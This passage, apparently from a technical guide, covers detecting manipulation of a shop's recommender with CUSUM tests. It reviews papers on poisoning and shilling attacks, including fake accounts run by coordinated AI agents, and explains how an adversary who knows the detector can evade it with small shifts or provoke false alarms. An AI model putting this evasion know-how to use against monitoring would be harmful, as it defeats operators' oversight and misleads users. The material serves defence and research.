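Editing the log imitates an adversary who swaps recommendations on their way to the user, but not one who submits fake ratings, because the effect of fake ratings depends on what the model learns from them. To simulate fake ratings, the operator has to add fake accounts to an offline copy of the training data, retrain the model, and replay the new model's recommendations. Each of these simulated attacks requires a training run, so the operator will have fewer of them than of edited logs.

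Missed attacks should be reported separately from detection delay. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) averages the delay over only the runs in which the detector raised an alarm after the change, and reports the number of misses alongside. Without that number, a detector that quickly catches one attack in ten would look better than one that catches every attack a little later. The paper starts its evaluation at the first window that lies entirely after the change, but an operator should measure the delay from the first attacked recommendation, because users see manipulated results from that point on.

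### Attacks by someone who knows the detector

For the last stage, the operator gives a colleague the baseline, the statistic and the threshold, and asks for the attack that diverts the most recommendations before the alarm. The colleague should try small shifts, slow ramps and short bursts, and should be able to read the current value of the sum. The table shows why this stage matters. It applies the earlier approximations to a CUSUM tuned to the five-point shift, and the last column allows any constant shift from kitchenware to garden tools:

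| γ | Average delay for the five-point attack | Recommendations the five-point attack diverts | Most that a constant shift diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 278 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 million | 601 | 30 | 1,100 |
| 100 million | 928 | 46 | 69,000 |

An adversary who knows the test can shift about 0.2 percentage points and go undetected for about a year on average when γ is 100 million, even though that setting looks good in the first three columns. The harm curve therefore needs to show the worst attack found at each γ, as Urbina and colleagues proposed for industrial systems. When the operator adds a second test for small shifts, the colleague should attack again, this time against the two tests together.

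### What recent attack papers measured

Researchers who design attacks on recommenders often test them against existing detectors, and recent results look bad for the detectors. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) attacks recommenders that generate the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. The researchers tested the attack against Fraudulent Action Propagation, a detector that starts from a few suspicious accounts and spreads suspicion through the items they share with others. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine users, the detector found between 0.0% and 1.2% of the injected users on three datasets, about the same as flagging 1% of all accounts at random.

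Zhang and colleagues also looked for unusual histories in the model's internal representations. This detector had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 against an older attack. It picked up some signal, but probably too little to justify acting on individual accounts.

The same propagation detector had an AUC of at most 0.22 in *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which means it usually ranked fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones. Reversing the ranking would give at least 0.78, but an operator would have to know in advance that this attack calls for it. A much simpler detector, based on which items appear together in a profile, reached 0.56 to 0.72. At the larger of two attack sizes, making the fake profiles less conspicuous lowered the simpler detector's AUC from 0.72 to 0.61 and cut the attack's effect by 45%. Mao and colleagues therefore claim a trade-off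 between effect and detectability, not that the attack is undetectable. The smaller attack used only five fake users, so its AUC values are rough.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on fake accounts run by a coordinated group of AI agents. The detectors found 26% to 35% of these accounts, and their F1 scores were between 0.29 and 0.35. F1 combines the share of fake accounts found with the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The same detectors had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.93 against three earlier attacks.

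The published accuracy, recall and precision for the new attack together imply that about half the tested accounts were fake and that the detectors flagged roughly 60% of the genuine ones, which is worse than guessing. The same calculation for one of the earlier attacks implies that only 30% to 40% of the tested accounts were fake. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much harder the new attack is to detect.

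The weakest evidence comes from *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers claim a significantly better evasion rate in the abstract, but they ran no detector. They judged stealth by comparing the films that two attacks inserted into one MovieLens user's history. The attack alters the histories of existing users, so a search for fake accounts would miss it.

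### Would a test on recommendations have worked?

All these detectors look for fake users or abnormal histories. Their failures don't show that a sequential test on the recommendations would fail too, and none of the four papers tried one. An attack can hide its accounts well and still change the recommendations a great deal, since changing them is its purpose.

Published results give a rough estimate of how many lists the detector needs. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on MovieLens, the agents raised the share of users with the target film in their top ten from 0.18% to 4.0%. If lists are independent and the operator knows the normal rate, each list adds an average of about 0.087 nats to the tally. The average tally reaches 13.8 nats, which is ln γ when γ is one million lists, after about 160 lists. Running a separate test for each of the roughly 1,700 films raises the number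 needed to about 245 lists.

The attack in *AlignPoison* is harder to see in overall counts, because it promotes the target only to users whose latest item is a particular popular product. In one experiment, the target's presence in those users' top ten rose by 36.7 percentage points. Suppose that 1% of users are in this position and that the target normally appears in 0.1% of lists. The delay then depends heavily on what the operator counts:

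| What the operator counts | Approximate number of lists until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The target's appearances after the popular product | 730 |
| The target's appearances in all lists | 3,900 |
| Category shares, with the shop's four categories | 185,000 |

Detection in the last row takes so many lists because the target fills only one of the ten places in each list, so less than 0.04 percentage points of exposure shifts between products. If the operator has to watch 20 popular products in combination with 3,700 possible targets, the number of lists needed in the first row rises to about 1,300.

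These numbers are optimistic because the researchers compared a poisoned model with a clean one trained on otherwise identical data. A real operator compares this week's model with last week's, and retraining changes which products appear together even without manipulation. The operator can measure those changes by replaying clean logs that include several releases.

### Estimating when the change began

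CUSUM's last restart gives one estimate of when the attack began, but the operator needs a range of plausible starting times to compare with its records. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method for constructing a confidence set for the starting time that works with any detector, including one whose inner workings are unknown.

Their method tests every step t before the alarm as a possible start of the attack. A step is implausible if the recommendations just before it already look attacked, or if those from t onwards still look normal. With both distributions known and independent observations, the operator computes two numbers for each t:

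- the largest likelihood ratio of q1 to q0 over any stretch that ends just before t
- the largest likelihood ratio of q0 to q1 over any stretch that begins at t

If t is the true start, both ratios behave like fair bets, and each has at most a 1/c chance of ever exceeding c. The operator therefore keeps t as a possible start if both ratios stay below 2/(αP), where α is the permitted error and P is the probability that a test on normal data would reach step t without an alarm. For a 95% set with γ at one million, the limit for a start one day into the shop's test is about 44, or 3.8 nats.

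The width of the set depends on D0 and D1. Each normal recommendation before the start adds 0.0129 nats of evidence, and each attacked one after it adds 0.0141, so the set for the five-point attack covers about 560 recommendations, or eight minutes. For a one-point attack it covers about three hours. If the attack built up gradually, the single distribution q1 is the wrong model and the set may miss the true start.

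Saha and Ramdas extend the method to cases where the distribution under attack is unknown and, under further conditions, to unknown baselines and dependent data. Their simulated examples include a stream of reviews that turns from mostly positive to mostly negative, but none involves a recommender.

The 95% guarantee holds only if the change came before the alarm. Saha and Ramdas prove that no set of steps up to the alarm can have an unconditional guarantee when the mean time to false alarm is finite. After a false alarm, the log contains no true starting time, but the method can still return a narrow window of, say, eight minutes. A narrow window is therefore not evidence that the attack is real.

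### Finding what gained and why

Next, the operator compares each product's share since the estimated start with its normal share. The data that triggered the alarm exaggerate the gain in garden tools' share, because an unusually strong run of garden tool recommendations makes the alarm sound sooner. Recommendations logged after the alarm don't have this bias. With another 10,000 of them, which the shop collects in about two and a half hours, the operator can estimate the share of garden tools to within 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 products, about 50 will appear to have changed at the usual 5% significance level by chance alone, so the operator needs a stricter significance threshold when testing products individually.

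The products that gained recommendations may share a seller, a supplier or a group of customers, but that link doesn't prove who was responsible. A rival could promote a seller's products to get that seller banned.

The release log and the trusted copy, which receives the same inputs as the live model, help to separate the explanations:

| Trusted copy | Release within the estimated window | What to check first |
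|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the live system | No | Swapped recommendations or tampering with the live model |
| Disagrees with the live system | Yes | Whether the operator updated the copy too |
| Agrees | Yes | The new training data, by retraining without recent accounts |
| Agrees | No | A change in users or stock, or manipulated inputs |
| Agrees, and shares are back to normal | No | A chance false alarm or a short burst |

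### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the shop suffers one attack a year and its detector raises one false alarm a month. In a typical year, the detector raises 12 false alarms and at most one real one, because it may miss the attack. At most about one alarm in 13 is therefore real. If seasonal changes and new models cause another two alarms a month, at most about one in 37 is real.

A higher threshold improves these odds at little cost when the attack is large:

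| False alarms | γ | Highest share of alarms that are real | Delay for the five-point attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3 million | 1 in 13 | 680 |
| One a year | 36.5 million | 1 in 2 | 860 |
| One in ten years | 365 million | 10 in 11 | 1,020 |

Raising the threshold to cut false alarms from one a month to one a year delays detection by less than three minutes. However, the shop's logs are far too short to confirm such a γ, and a higher threshold lets a covert adversary manipulate the recommendations more without triggering an alarm.

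An alternative is to keep the threshold and restart the test at once. If the five-point attack is still running, a second alarm will almost certainly follow within 1,500 recommendations, or 22 minutes. On normal data with a γ of three million, the chance of a second alarm in that time is about one in 2,000. A second alarm therefore turns odds of 12 to 1 against an attack into odds of about 165 to 1 in favour, if chance is the only other explanation. It does not rule out a new season or a wrong baseline, because those would trigger the second alarm too.

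### Fallback, investigation or restart

The right response to an alarm depends on the probability that it is real and on how much harm each mistake would do. A fallback replaces the live recommender with something safer, such as an older model or a fixed list of popular products. If one alarm in 13 is real, an automatic fallback is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents in a real attack is more than 13 times the harm done by using it. This may be true for a map service that could send drivers into danger, but it probably isn't for a shop that could recommend too many spades.

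For most alarms, the shop should therefore restart the test, save the logs and investigate. It can switch to the fallback if a second alarm follows or if the trusted copy disagrees with the live system. A partial fallback costs less. For instance, the shop can limit the suspicious products to their normal share until someone finds the cause.

To restart the detector, the operator sets the sum back to zero. The operator should keep the old baseline until someone has traced the change to a legitimate cause, because a new baseline could include the effects of an attack still in progress.

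### Provoked false alarms

An adversary who knows how the operator responds to an alarm can set one off on purpose. This takes little traffic if the test uses one fixed baseline for all customers. In the earlier example, gardeners see garden tools 46% of the time. If fake accounts that look like gardeners make up 14% of page loads, the overall share of garden tools rises from 10% to 15%. With γ at three million, the alarm sounds after about 870 recommendations, so the adversary needs about 120 page loads spread over 13 minutes.

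The recommender is working correctly in this case, and a test that scores each recommendation in its context would not raise an alarm. An operator without such a test may react in a way that helps the adversary. Ten provoked alarms a month would reduce the share of real ones to about one in 133, and staff might then raise the threshold or stop investigating alarms. If every alarm triggers the fallback, the adversary can switch off the normal recommender whenever it likes. It can also use the fake accounts to attract recommendations of a competitor's products, which would cast suspicion on the competitor.

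The timing of alarms offers some protection against deliberate provocation. Chance false alarms occur at a steady average rate. If that rate is one a month, the probability of three or more in a given week is about one in 560. Such a cluster suggests a poor baseline, dependent data or provocation, and the operator should find out which before changing the threshold. Splitting the alarms by account age or traffic source will often help, since the adversary's page loads must come from particular accounts or sources.

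The adversary can also learn from a visible fallback that it has crossed the threshold, and by repeating the experiment with smaller shifts it can find out how much the detector tolerates. Operators can prevent this by investigating before they change anything on the page, but a real attack then runs for longer. At 100,000 recommendations a day, the five-point attack diverts about 210 more recommendations for each hour of waiting, seven times as many as it diverted before the first alarm at a γ of one million.
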